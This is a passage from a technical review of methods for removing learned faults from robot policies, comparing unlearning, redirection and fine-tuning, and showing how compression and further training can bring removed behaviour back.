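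VLA-Forget's advantage over NPO is much smaller, three or four points on most measures, and results typically varied by one to three points between training runs. VLA-Forget also lowered the policy's accuracy by 21 points on actions it was supposed to keep. Since the comparison includes neither the unedited policy nor one retrained without the forget set, it's hard to judge how much of its ability the robot kept.

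Engineers can use the learning rate to trade task success for fewer violations. At a tenth of the chosen rate, task success was 80% and violations were 11%. At ten times the chosen rate, task success fell to 62% and violations to 3%.

Ranjan and Polyzou also edited the parts separately, to test whether all three are necessary.

| Parts edited | Forgetting score | Task success (%) | Violations (%) |
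|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 85 | 65 | 12 |
| Projector | 82 | 75 | 15 |
| Language model | 90 | 74 | 8 |
| Projector and language model | 92 | 77 | 6 |
| All three | 93 | 78 | 5 |

The paper concludes that unwanted behaviour is spread over the whole model. The results support a weaker claim, since editing the encoder as well as the other two parts changed each measure by only one point. This kind of experiment also cannot locate a fault, because an edit to a later part may stop the arm even if the encoder still confuses the cups.

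Engineers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory on a robot's small on-board computer, and this can partly undo an edit. Using 4-bit weights raised violations from 5% to 16% after gradient ascent, and from 5% to 8% after VLA-Forget.

### Recorded data and the cup example

Ranjan and Polyzou call their measure of task success closed-loop, which would mean that the policy's actions changed what it saw next. But the data they name are recordings, which can't respond to a policy. They used subsets of Open X-Embodiment and a recorded set of PushT images, adding a written instruction to the PushT set. PushT also exists as a simulation, so some of the runs may have been interactive, but none seem to have used a physical robot, which Ranjan and Polyzou leave to future work. Their success rates are therefore not comparable with those from Li and colleagues' cup-carrying arm,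 where a person could see whether the cup arrived.

The blue and red cups appear only in a drawing that illustrates the problem. A table of settings lists a benchmark with coloured objects, where the policy should forget a blue object, but the results don't include it. On PushT, the forget set was 30% of the data, selected by instruction. So the tests measured whether a policy loses the ability to reproduce chosen actions, and nobody has yet shown that VLA-Forget makes a robot take the right cup.

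### Redirection: teaching the alternative

Redirection trains the policy towards the wanted action in the situations where it took the unwanted one. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Uncloning*, developed a version called MoRE, for "mode redirection". A mode is one of several ways of doing a task. Their main example is a robot that has learned from varied demonstrations to hand over a knife either handle first or blade first. Both modes complete the task, but only handle first is acceptable in a home.

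Engineers first label a set of recordings by mode, then train a small classifier to recognise the mode from the policy's internal signals. For π0.5, the classifier receives an average of the image and instruction signals, taken just before the part that generates movement. For a diffusion policy, it receives the observation and the action the policy is about to take.

Next they freeze the classifier and use it to train the policy. The loss is

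imitation loss on the wanted examples + γ · redirect loss on the unwanted ones,

where the redirect loss is −log q, and q is the probability that the classifier gives to the wanted modes. If q rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the redirect loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11. Because the classifier takes its input from the policy, its gradient shows how to change the policy's weights so that an unwanted example comes to look like a wanted one. The imitation loss serves as the retain loss and keeps the robot competent. After fewer than 500 training steps, the engineers discard the classifier, and the edited policy runs exactly as fast as the original.

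MoRE applies the redirect loss only at moments when the classifier gives the unwanted mode a probability below 0.5. With two modes, these are the moments that already look more like the wanted behaviour than the unwanted one. Early in a reach, the arm could still go to either cup, and a small correction can determine which one it picks up. Once the gripper is closing on the red cup, redirecting it towards the blue one would spoil the movement. Removing the limit lowered success from 80.7% to 72.7% on a task in which a robot pushes an object around a wall.

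Both parts of the loss matter. On a task with a four-legged robot, the full method reached a success rate of 84.3%. Training only on the wanted examples, which is ordinary fine-tuning, left the rate at 49.0%, about where it started. Redirection alone reduced it to 27.0% because the robot often failed to finish.

### How well redirection worked

Wang and colleagues count a run as successful only if the robot completes the task in a desired way. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for diffusion policies in simulation. Contrastive preference learning trains the policy on preferred and rejected runs, while DynaGuide steers the policy as it runs, without changing it.

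| Task | Modes | Original | Preference learning | DynaGuide | MoRE | Retrained on wanted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 50.0 | 90.3 | 49.7 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Push around a wall | 2 | 37.0 | 50.7 | 70.0 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Push between pillars | 4 | 21.5 | 49.5 | 34.3 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| Four-legged robot | 2 | 50.0 | 67.7 | 50.3 | 84.3 | 100.0 |

The abstract by Wang and colleagues reports an average gain of 44 percentage points over eight simulated and real tasks. The body of the paper gives this figure for only the four simulated tasks, which matches the average gain of 44.3 in the table.

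The low starting scores come partly from the experimental design. Wang and colleagues treat each mode in turn as the wanted one and average the results, so a policy that always finishes and has two modes to choose from must score 50%, whatever its preferences. On average, MoRE started from policies that already used the wanted mode in a fair share of runs, which is easier than starting from the policies in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which rarely went for the requested object.

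Redirection can also make a policy somewhat less competent. The four-legged robot always reached its goal before the edit and did so in 84.7% of runs afterwards. On π0.5, the method fell further short of retraining. It raised success on the wall task from 41% to 72%, while retraining reached 82%. On the pillar task it reached 59%, compared with 80.5% for retraining. The edited π0.5 got past the pillars in 87% of runs, so in more than a quarter of all runs it took a route it was supposed to avoid.

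Wang and colleagues tested MoRE on a real arm in four tasks, with 10 or 20 runs for each wanted mode or combination of modes. Diffusion policies did well. For example, a robot that put bottles in one of three places kept to the permitted places in 90% to 100% of runs. The knife handover, which used π0.5, was harder. After the policy was edited to pass the handle first, the robot did so in 12 of 20 runs, failed to complete the handover in five, and still offered the blade in three. Wang and colleagues describe MoRE as a way of controlling behaviour, not a certified safety measure, which seems right given that the edited robot still sometimes offered the blade.

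A simpler form of redirection needs no classifier. For each moment around the point where good and bad runs diverge, engineers find what a good demonstration did in a similar situation and train the policy towards that action. Li and colleagues used this method on their cup-carrying arm, and the edited ACT policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

### Redirection and the wrong cup

To repair the cup-fetching robot with MoRE, engineers would have to label the runs "took the cup that was named" and "took another cup", and include requests for both colours in the editing data. If they instead labelled runs "red cup" and "blue cup" and chose blue as the behaviour to keep, the edit would teach the robot to avoid the red cup even when someone wants it. On π0.5, the classifier receives signals from the instruction as well as the image, so it could in principle learn whether the robot took the named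 cup. Whether it would is unknown, because all the published tests use modes that are right or wrong regardless of the instruction.

Engineers can edit a policy using its own runs instead of searching the training data. In one test on Push-T, Wang and colleagues used about 100 runs, labelled by what the robot did. Success rose from 48% to 88%, compared with 98.3% when they used the original demonstrations. In the cup example, someone would ask the robot for one cup or the other a hundred times and note which it took.

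With VLA-Forget, flawed demonstrations that were never found could remain in the retain set and keep reinforcing the fault. Labelling runs by their outcome avoids this weakness, because the robot's behaviour reflects all the flawed examples, found or not. SOUL has the same advantage.

This method needs some successful runs to train on. If the robot takes the red cup every time, a person has to demonstrate them. The classifier must also detect the coming mistake while the arm can still avoid it, which may be impossible if successful and failed runs look identical until the last moment.

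### Agents that learn from reward

Some robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which each action earns a numerical reward and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. Many such agents contain a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the policy. Later rewards count for less. Several unlearning methods change this function.

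Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, consider agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, called trajectories. In the first phase, they change the policy to maximise

(average Q on the retain set) − λ · (average Q on the forget set).

In the first phase, the agent learns to choose lower-value actions in situations from the forgotten trajectories and higher-value actions in other situations, while it keeps updating its value function, Q, from the recorded rewards. These opposing objectives can make training unstable, so a second phase brings the new value function closer to the original on the retain set.

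Gong and colleagues tested an unlearning method on three simulated walking robots and six learning algorithms, removing 1% or 5% of the training trajectories. Unlearning took 10,000 training steps and a little over three minutes, while retraining took a million steps and more than three hours. The average reward after unlearning was within about 2% of the retrained agents'.

To test whether an agent had forgotten a trajectory, Gong and colleagues built a detector that compares the agent's value estimates along that trajectory with those of agents known to have trained on it. After the edit, the detector no longer recognised 90.5% to 99.5% of the targeted trajectories, depending on the machine. However, it also misses about a fifth of the trajectories that an agent did train on. With one of the six algorithms, PLAS-P, it still recognised 40% to 61% of the forgotten trajectories on two of the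 machines. Gong and colleagues suggest that the detector may be wrong in those cases.

Gong and colleagues define forgetting as doing worse in the situations that the forgotten trajectories contain. The first phase of their method aims for this, which is a problem when the goal is to repair a fault. If the robot had reached for the wrong cup when asked for the blue one, forgetting those trajectories would teach it to act badly on that request, when it should learn to act well. In their main tests, the forgotten trajectories came from the same policy as the rest, so there was no fault to repair.

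A robot trained with rewards may not need to forget a bad reach. Suppose the instruction was "blue" and the robot reached for the red cup. If the recording gives that reach zero reward, the value function learns to assign it a low value, so the bad example is useful. The damage comes from a wrong reward, such as a point for reaching for the red cup. Where engineers can find such rewards, correcting them and training further is a more direct remedy than deleting the examples.

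### Removing one input

In *Selective Amnesia*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) remove the influence of one thing the agent observes, rather than the influence of a set of examples. One possible use they mention is removing driving behaviour that comes from a faulty sensor. The method would also suit a policy that has learned to brake when the dashboard light is on.

Their method works on a table that lists the value of every action in every situation. Where the unwanted input has changed from its default, they replace the value with the one for the same situation with the input at its default. Earlier steps in the run depended on that value, so they work backwards and recompute each one as

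Q(earlier step) = reward + γ · Q(next step),

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. Suppose the value at some step falls from 20 to 10, γ is 0.9 and the earlier steps earn no reward. The value one step before falls from 18 to 9, and two steps before from 16.2 to 8.1. Finally, the agent chooses its best actions again from the revised table.

On a chain of six positions and a grid of nine squares, the edited agent matched one that had never had the input. On CliffWalking, a larger grid with a dangerous edge, the two agents chose the same action 85.76% of the time on average. These are toy problems, and a camera image has far too many possible values for a table. Yang and colleagues describe their method as also suitable for neural networks, but all the experiments they report use tables.

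Another theoretical approach plans for data removal before training starts. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that adds noise during learning, which limits how much any one user's data can affect the result. The algorithm can't help with a policy that has already been trained without it.

### Why these methods don't carry over to imitation

A policy that learns purely by imitation has no value function, so TrajDeleter's approach cannot be used for behaviour cloning from scratch, as Li and colleagues point out. The recordings contain the person's actions but no rewards, and the policy learns only which action goes with which observation. It doesn't estimate that the red cup is worth less than the blue one, so there is no value for TrajDeleter's first phase to lower or for Yang and colleagues to recompute.

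Engineers could add a value function by scoring recorded runs, say 1 for the requested cup and 0 for any other, and training the function on those scores. But they would then have the labelled runs that MoRE needs. MoRE's classifier does part of the same job by supplying a score that depends smoothly on the policy's weights, so training can raise it. The classifier needs only labels for whole runs, with no estimate of future reward at each step.

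### What each method needs

| Method | Bad examples | Examples of correct behaviour | Original training data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes | No | None |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | Only to limit damage | Only the bad examples | A rule for when to stop |
| VLA-Forget | Yes | Yes, including near neighbours | Used in the tests, but similar recordings might do | None |
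| MoRE | Yes, or the robot's own bad runs | Yes, or its good runs | No | Labels for each behaviour |
| TrajDeleter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rewards and a value function |
| Yang and colleagues' method | No | No | No | Rewards, recorded runs and a table of values |

*Who Taught the Robot That?* notes that VLA-Forget, MoRE and TrajDeleter all assume a fixed dataset. That assumption doesn't hold for a robot that keeps learning from the people around it.

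For the wrong cup, MoRE looks the most promising of these edits because it trains towards correct behaviour, has worked on real arms, and can be used by a company without the original data. But it needs examples of correct behaviour, and anyone who has those can first try fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning was enough for π0.5 in the cup-carrying experiment but achieved nothing on the four-legged robot. It takes a few hundred training steps and some test runs to try, and if it fails, the labelled runs can still be used for redirection.

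## Testing whether the fault is gone

An edited robot that fetches the right cup ten times in a row may still have the fault, which may appear only from certain starting positions or return when someone compresses the policy or trains it further. In Li and colleagues' cup-carrying experiment, three ways of testing edited policies often gave conflicting results: running them on the robot, comparing their actions with those of retrained policies, and looking for traces of the flawed demonstrations.

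### Success on the robot

Li and colleagues trained ACT, π0.5 and a diffusion policy on the 130 cup demonstrations, 30 of them flawed. They made three edits to each policy: redirection towards the actions of similar good demonstrations, gradient ascent on the 30 flawed ones, and fine-tuning on the 100 good ones for the same number of steps as redirection. Only ACT and π0.5 ran on the robot.

The researchers tested every policy from the same 20 cup positions, which they set with a template and then took the template away before filming. They later scored 200 video clips in shuffled order without knowing which policy each one showed. Only one score differed from the one noted during the trials.

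The results for ACT were as follows.

| Version of ACT | Successes in 20 trials | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the 30 | 20 | None |
| Redirection | 18 | Dropped the cup short (1) |
| Fine-tuning | 9 | Swung and knocked the target over (8) |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | Swung and knocked the target over (10) |
| Unedited | 5 | Swung and knocked the target over (14) |

For π0.5, the table also gives the average angle of the arm's base when it released the cup.

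| Version of π0.5 | Successes in 20 trials | Release angle | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the 30 | 19 | 15.1° | Dropped the cup short (1) |
| Redirection | 17 | 14.3° | Dropped the cup short (3) |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 13.8° | Dropped the cup short (1) |
| Gradient ascent | 8 | 13.3° | Swung and knocked the target over (9) |
| Unedited | 2 | 11.3° | Swung and knocked the target over (17) |

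The kind of failure matters as much as the number, because a success rate alone does not distinguish the taught fault from other failures. After redirection, neither policy knocked the target over by swinging into it, so the taught fault had disappeared from these trials, although the robot still failed occasionally.

Twenty trials can't establish that redirection works as well as retraining. The paired test that Li and colleagues used counts the starting positions where one policy succeeded and the other failed. For ACT there were two, both in favour of retraining, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.5). A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six such positions, all favouring the same policy. An edited policy could therefore fail in five of the 20 trials, and the test would find no significant difference from a policy that succeeded in all of them.

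Measuring the movement gives more information from the same trials. The release angle alone separates runs of the unedited π0.5 from runs of the retrained one with an AUC of 0.958, where 0.5 is guessing. After redirection, the AUC drops to 0.634. But the angle can't fully explain the results, since gradient ascent had 8 successes and fine-tuning had 18, even though their angles ended up within half a degree of each other.

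### Distance from a retrained policy

Another test gives two policies the same recorded observations and measures how far apart their actions are. Two policies trained on identical data still differ somewhat, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Li and colleagues therefore first measured the distance between independently retrained policies. This distance is the retrain floor, and an edited policy can't be expected to get closer to a retrained one than that.

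They measured it separately for different stages of the flawed demonstrations. The most important stage is the branch, where the flawed movement departs from the good one. There, three retrained ACT policies differed from one another by 1.81 units on average (the units are those of the arm's joint positions). The unedited policy was 3.99 from the retrained one, and redirection brought this down to 3.45. Redirection thus closed

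(3.99 − 3.45) / (3.99 − 1.81) ≈ 25%

of the gap.

This number depends heavily on how one measures it. The floor is 7.27 near the end of the demonstrations and 3.77 averaged over all stages. Compared with that average, the redirected policy's 3.45 at the branch would look as good as retraining. ACT also plans 50 steps ahead but carries out only the first 25 before it plans again. Over all 50 steps, redirection closed 75% of the gap, three times as much as over the 25 steps the robot carries out.

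Sometimes the test doesn't work because retrained policies differ too much from one another. With the diffusion policy, the unedited version's extra distance from the retrained one was within this normal variation, so Li and colleagues couldn't calculate how much of the gap an edit had closed.

### Traces of the flawed demonstrations

A membership attack is used to infer whether a model was trained on a particular example. It usually relies on the model's loss, which tends to be lower on training examples than on similar examples the model hasn't seen. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds robot policies highly vulnerable to such attacks. Developers often train these policies for many rounds on a small dataset, and an outsider can observe the resulting movements.

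Li and colleagues compared the 30 flawed demonstrations used in training with ten similar recordings left out of training. They averaged the policy's loss over 64 frames of each recording. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training demonstration has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unused one. The unedited ACT scored 1.000, so every training demonstration had a lower loss than every unused one. Retrained policies averaged 0.639. The ideal score is 0.5, but with so few recordings, random regroupings gave scores from 0.24 to 0.76.

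The AUC can mislead because it uses only the order of the losses. Suppose two training demonstrations have losses of 0.2 and 0.4, and two unused ones have 0.3 and 0.5. In three of the four possible pairs, the training demonstration has the lower loss, so the AUC is 0.75. If an edit multiplies every loss by five, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the policy fits all four demonstrations much worse, and an auditor could tell from the higher losses that someone had tampered with it.

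The remedy is to also look at the size of the loss. The last column of the table divides the policy's average loss on the 30 flawed demonstrations by the average loss of retrained policies on the same demonstrations. A ratio below 1 means the policy still fits the flawed demonstrations unusually well, and a ratio above 1 means the edit went too far.

| Version of ACT | Distance from retrained policy at the branch | AUC | Loss ratio |
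|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.81 (floor) | 0.639 | 1 |
| Unedited | 3.99 | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning, 200 steps | 3.92 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Redirection, 200 steps | 3.45 | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent, 50 steps | 3.96 | 0.997 | 0.38 |
| Gradient ascent, 100 steps | 4.30 | 0.940 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 5.25 | 0.650 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent, 300 steps | 8.01 | 0.557 | 1.59 |
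| Gradient ascent, 400 steps | 7.97 | 0.533 | 1.83 |

Unlearning with 300 steps of gradient ascent succeeds when judged by AUC alone, but it leaves the policy's loss on the flawed demonstrations 59% higher than that of a policy retrained without them. The policy's actions are also twice as far from the retrained policy's as they were before unlearning.

How far gradient ascent raises the loss depends partly on chance. Li and colleagues repeated it on two more unedited policies, trained the same way from different random starts. With the same settings, the loss ratios were 0.91 and 1.19 instead of 1.83. The method raises the loss towards a target calculated from the policy's own losses, and this target settled at a different level each time. In the run that ended at 0.91, the average loss was nearly right but the AUC was still 0.913, so the loss ratio, too, can mislead when used alone.

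To combine the measurements, they trained 19 policies on the good demonstrations and calculated how unusual each was compared with the others. They then did the same for every edited policy. The p-value is

(1 + number of retrained policies at least as unusual) / 20.

Every version in the table except the retrained one was more unusual than all 19, which gives 1/20 = 0.05, the lowest possible value. Redirection came closest to passing. The test can reject a claim that an edit is equivalent to retraining, but passing it wouldn't prove the claim. The test is mainly a research tool, since a company that had retrained its policy even once could use the retrained policy.

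### Repaired but still traceable

The redirected ACT succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, yet its AUC was the same as before the edit. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they redirected the two additional ACT policies. With π0.5, the robot succeeded 17 times after redirection and 18 times after fine-tuning, but the AUC remained 1.000 in both cases.

To find out why, they calculated the loss ratio separately for each stage of the flawed demonstrations.

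| Stage | Share of frames | Unedited | Redirection | Gradient ascent, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the branch | 46.6% | 0.33 | 0.52 | 2.31 |
| Branch | 8.6% | 0.26 | 1.07 | 2.19 |
| Just after | 7.8% | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.27 |
| Remainder | 37.0% | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.30 |

The traces are gone at the branch, where redirection trains the policy, but they remain in most other frames. The attack averages over the whole demonstration, so it includes those frames.

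This edit would have failed if the person who recorded the demonstrations had asked for their removal. The shortfall matters much less to a company that only wants the cup in the right place, because nearly half the frames come from before the branch, when the person was still moving the arm correctly, and it does no harm if the policy retains those.

The last 37% are more concerning. They show the arm well into the wrong movement, where the edited policy still acts much as it did before. Its distance from the retrained policy is 15.90, compared with 16.51 for the unedited policy and a floor of 7.27. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the repair holds only in situations the robot normally reaches. If a knock or a slipping grip moves the arm onto the old path, the policy may well follow it to the wrong release. Engineers could test for this by starting some trials with the arm already partway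 along that path.

Traces also matter if the policy is going to change again, because whatever remains of the fault might then resurface.

### How successful trials can miss a fault

The unedited π0.5 failed from 18 of the 20 cup positions and worked normally from the other two. Anyone who tested it only from those two would have found nothing wrong. After an edit, the fault could survive at a few positions that nobody tests.

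A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials from randomly chosen positions could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate above 1% at the same confidence, the robot would have to succeed 299 times in a row.

Comparing actions on recorded data is quicker, but it doesn't predict success well. Fine-tuning moved π0.5's actions only 4.6% of the way towards the retrained policy's, but successes rose from 2 to 18. Redirection moved ACT's actions by 25% with a similar result. Most recorded frames probably have little effect on where the cup ends up, so a small change at the right moment can matter more than a large average change.

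Loss on the flawed examples is also a poor guide. In the simulated task with the T-shaped block, Li and colleagues used gradient ascent at a strength chosen in advance. This raised the loss on the mirrored demonstrations by 40% to 78%, but the success rate rose by only 1.6 percentage points on average, within the variation between training runs. Stronger gradient ascent raised the success rate by 2.4 to 11.6 points, but also raised the loss on the good demonstrations by 34% to 69%.

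### Fourteen methods on a simulated robot

Li and colleagues also compared 14 methods on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a can and puts it down elsewhere. The policy had learned from 240 demonstrations, 60 of them flawed. They measured

recovery = (edited success − unedited success) / (retrained success − unedited success).

A recovery of 100% means the edit works as well as retraining, and a negative recovery means the policy got worse. If the unedited policy succeeds in 30% of runs and the retrained one in 60%, a recovery of −68% means the edited policy succeeds in about 10%.

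| Method | Recovery | Difference between its AUC and the retrained policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection | +12% to +33% | 0.210 |
| Fine-tuning | −3.5% | 0.249 |
| NPO | −68% | 0.135 |
| SSD | −98% | 0.157 |
| EU-k | −101% | 0.008 |

Redirection was the only one of the 14 methods that helped, and it recovered at most a third of the gap. According to the paper's summary, the other 13 made success 68% to 101% worse. In the detailed results, however, fine-tuning lost only 3.5% on average, and three methods from an earlier batch lost between 46% and 130%. Twelve methods therefore did serious damage. When Li and colleagues tuned the main alternatives separately, the best still had a recovery of −31%.

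EU-k, which resets the last layers of the network and trains them again, had almost the same membership-attack AUC as a retrained policy, but it also destroyed the robot's ability to do the task. A policy that can no longer do anything fits the demonstrations it trained on no better than any others, so a membership attack can produce the same AUC for a ruined policy as for one that has unlearned the data.

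NPO's result is a reason for caution about the VLA-Forget experiments, in which NPO came within about four points of the best method. Ranjan and Polyzou edited a much larger policy and relied largely on recorded data, so the two results don't contradict each other. But an edit that looks nearly harmless on recorded data could do much worse once the robot has to act in situations its own mistakes have created.

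### Limits of the cup experiment

The robot trials cover one task on one arm, and the policies ran one after another. A fault in the rig interrupted the trials of the unedited ACT for 29 minutes. Li and colleagues have published a plan for a follow-up that runs the policies in random order over several sessions.

The researchers also made the fault themselves and knew all 30 flawed demonstrations, so the discovery rate was 100%. Finding them would normally be harder. In the can task, they ranked the demonstrations by loss and picked the 60 most suspicious. All 60 were flawed when the researchers had constructed the fault, but only 43% of the picks were correct when the bad demonstrations came from less skilled people.

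The type of fault also suited redirection, which needs moments when the robot is still in a familiar situation but the recorded action is wrong. In the mirrored demonstrations of the T-shaped block, only 3.65% of frames met this condition. That was below the 5% minimum Li and colleagues set beforehand, so they didn't try redirection on them. They left out random errors in the actions because ordinary fine-tuning worked best on those.

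### Faults that return after compression

Quantization, which compresses a policy by storing its weights at lower precision, can partly undo an edit, as it did with VLA-Forget. A 4-bit weight can take 16 possible values, and an 8-bit weight can take 256. The table gives the percentage of runs in which Ranjan and Polyzou's edited versions of OpenVLA did something forbidden.

| Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
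|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| SalUn | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| NPO | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| VLA-Forget | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Ranjan and Polyzou conclude that compression weakens forgetting with every method. SalUn's forgetting score did worsen, from 89 to 78 at 4 bits, but its violations fell. Compression may have made the policy less capable of any action, forbidden or not, but the comparison doesn't include task success after compression. It also doesn't include a compressed version of the unedited policy, so some of the new violations could be ordinary compression errors rather than the old behaviour returning.

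Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, explain how compression can undo an edit. It replaces each weight w with

Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08, and an edit changes another weight from 0.023 to 0.024. With 4 bits, the step Δ is 0.01, so both round to 0.02 and the edit disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.000625, and the two values stay distinct.

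Unlearning edits tend to be small because engineers try not to damage the rest of the model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, language models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit compression. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after unlearning with standard methods, over 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value as before.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found 8-bit compression harmless in a language model. But in the robot policy edited by gradient ascent, most of the new violations appeared at 8 bits.

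One way to make an edit survive is to concentrate it in fewer weights. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) points out that, for the same overall size of edit, each weight that changes then changes more. If only 1% of the weights change, each moves √100 = 10 times as far as if all of them changed. This may help explain why VLA-Forget and SalUn, which change selected parts of the model, held up better than gradient ascent. However, SSD is also selective, and its violations rose by six points.

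It isn't clear how much forgetting or usefulness is lost by making unlearning survive compression. Khan and Sohel tested seven methods and found none that forgot well, kept the model useful and survived 4-bit compression all at once. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method, JensUn, that left a language model unable to answer any of the forgotten questions correctly, even after 8-bit or 4-bit compression.

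Compression can also cause new problems. *Think Before You Distill* (2026) finds that compressed robot policies perform much worse than the originals when the lighting or the objects' starting positions change slightly. Engineers should therefore test the compressed policy itself, with objects in varied starting positions, and compare it with a compressed copy of the unedited policy.

### Faults that return after further training

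Companies often train a model further, for instance to teach a robot a new task. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects image classifiers that have undergone unlearning. In one experiment, the forget set was a tenth of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, chosen because they were unusual. After unlearning, the models recognised about half of these pictures, as did a model retrained without them. The researchers then trained the unlearned models further on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. With many of the methods, accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

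The extra training can't have taught the models those pictures, so the information must still have been in the models. The effect didn't occur with typical aeroplanes, which a model recognises whether or not it has trained on them. Mislabelled pictures are unusual for their label, so a model's wrong answers on them could return as its right answers on the unusual aeroplanes did, but Siddiqui and colleagues didn't test this.

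In experiments, edits resisted further training better when they had moved the weights a long way from the original model. Small changes therefore seem to be a weakness under further training as well as under compression. Large changes are more likely to damage the model, which is why most methods avoid them.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models, where training on harmless text that doesn't contain the forgotten material can bring that material back.

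Flawed examples that nobody found make the problem worse. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) marked 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with a small patch and gave them a wrong label, much as Goel and colleagues did in their trigger experiments. They then edited the model's last layer, knowing only 10% of the marked pictures, and the share of new marked pictures given the wrong label fell to 1.5%. But a single training step on 120 clean pictures and eight marked ones raised the share to 97%. The same step left it at 1% to 2% in a model that had never learned the trigger. The earlier layers still recognised the mark, and the step reconnected it to the wrong label.

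Ordinary training would probably bring the fault back more slowly. With 90% of the marked pictures still in the data, a random batch of 128 contains about one marked picture, not eight. But a parcel company that keeps training on its old pictures will go through many batches, so the fault could still return.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no test of a model's outputs can establish that it has forgotten something. For any model, one can build another that gives identical outputs but keeps all the old internal features, connected to the output by weights of zero. They suggest probing each layer and comparing the results with those from several retrained models. A retrained model is the right comparison because it may also separate the forgotten examples from the others, using what it learned from other data.

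Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, make the same comparison when they try to restore a class that an image classifier was supposed to forget. They retrain only the last layer, using artificial data instead of images. Several unlearning methods left the class recoverable, but only some of them left it more recoverable than in a model never trained on it.

Proof of complete removal matters less for a fault than for privacy. If the parcel model never changes again, a remaining feature that has no effect on its outputs can't cause it to reject a parcel. If the company plans to train the model further, it can first train a copy on the data it intends to use, then test the copy on sound parcels photographed through a smeared lens. The same test would work for a robot, but these experiments used only image classifiers and language models, so nobody knows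 how quickly a robot's faulty behaviour would return.

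## Removing one person's corrections from a robot that keeps learning

A robot in a shared home or small clinic may learn for weeks from several people who correct it in turn. One of them may then move out, withdraw consent or turn out to have taught it something wrong. The operator can delete that person's corrections, but those corrections had already changed the robot that the other people were correcting.

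Suppose Anna teaches a robot to go through the lower of two gaps in a wall. By the time Ben starts correcting the robot, it already heads for the lower gap, so he steps in at different moments and for different reasons than he otherwise would. Deleting Anna's data leaves Ben's corrections, which her teaching influenced, in the training set. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna measure how much of a person's influence survives this kind of deletion and find that it depends mainly on how people correct the robot.

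### Two simulated tasks

Removing Anna should ideally produce the robot that would exist if she had never corrected it. Retraining on the remaining data, which is the reference used for fixed datasets, doesn't produce that robot, because the data still include Ben's reactions to her. A real operator can't ask everyone else to repeat weeks of corrections, so Pathak and Krishna replaced the people with programs that have fixed preferences and reran the whole deployment without the removed user.

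In the first task, a robot on a flat map picks up an object, carries it through one of two gaps in a wall and puts it down in a target area. User A prefers the low gap and a low position in the target area. User B prefers the high gap and a high position, and user C prefers the high gap, a middle position and slow movement. In the second task, a simulated arm with three joints lifts an object over a block and onto a shelf. The users disagree about the direction of the elbow, where on the shelf the object should go and how fast the arm should move. Some experiments add a harmful user, H, who wants the object just outside the target area or off the shelf, so a robot that obeys H fails the task.

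The robot starts with a policy trained on 200 demonstrations. In each session, one user watches ten attempts and corrects them, and the policy then trains for 200 steps. Half of each training batch comes from the new corrections, a quarter from the corrections of all earlier sessions (the replay buffer) and a quarter from the original demonstrations. Three users get four sessions each, and they either take turns or do their sessions in blocks.

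Pathak and Krishna compare two policies by giving both the same 1,000 situations and averaging the difference between their actions. The noise floor is the average distance between reruns with different random seeds, and it corresponds to the retrain floor in the cup experiment. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) warns that results for image classifiers can depend on the seed of the original training run. Most of the robot comparisons use 20 seeds.

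### Taking over and nudging

A user who takes over drives the robot until the end of the attempt, so every recorded action is the user's own. A user who nudges only shifts what the robot is doing. The robot then carries out, and later learns from, the blend

a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_person,

where a_robot is the action the robot would have taken, a_person is the one the user wants, and the correction strength α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, nudging is the same as taking over.

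Count movement towards the high gap as positive. Anna has taught the robot to move towards the low gap at 0.04 units per step, and Ben wants it to move towards the high gap at the same speed. With α = 0.3, the recorded action is

0.7 × (−0.04) + 0.3 × 0.04 = −0.016.

Ben pushed towards the high gap, but the example stored under his name trains the robot to go towards the low one, only more slowly. If Anna had never taught the robot and it had been going straight ahead, the same wish would have produced 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.04 = +0.012. Anna's teaching changed the direction of Ben's stored correction, and deleting her data won't undo this.

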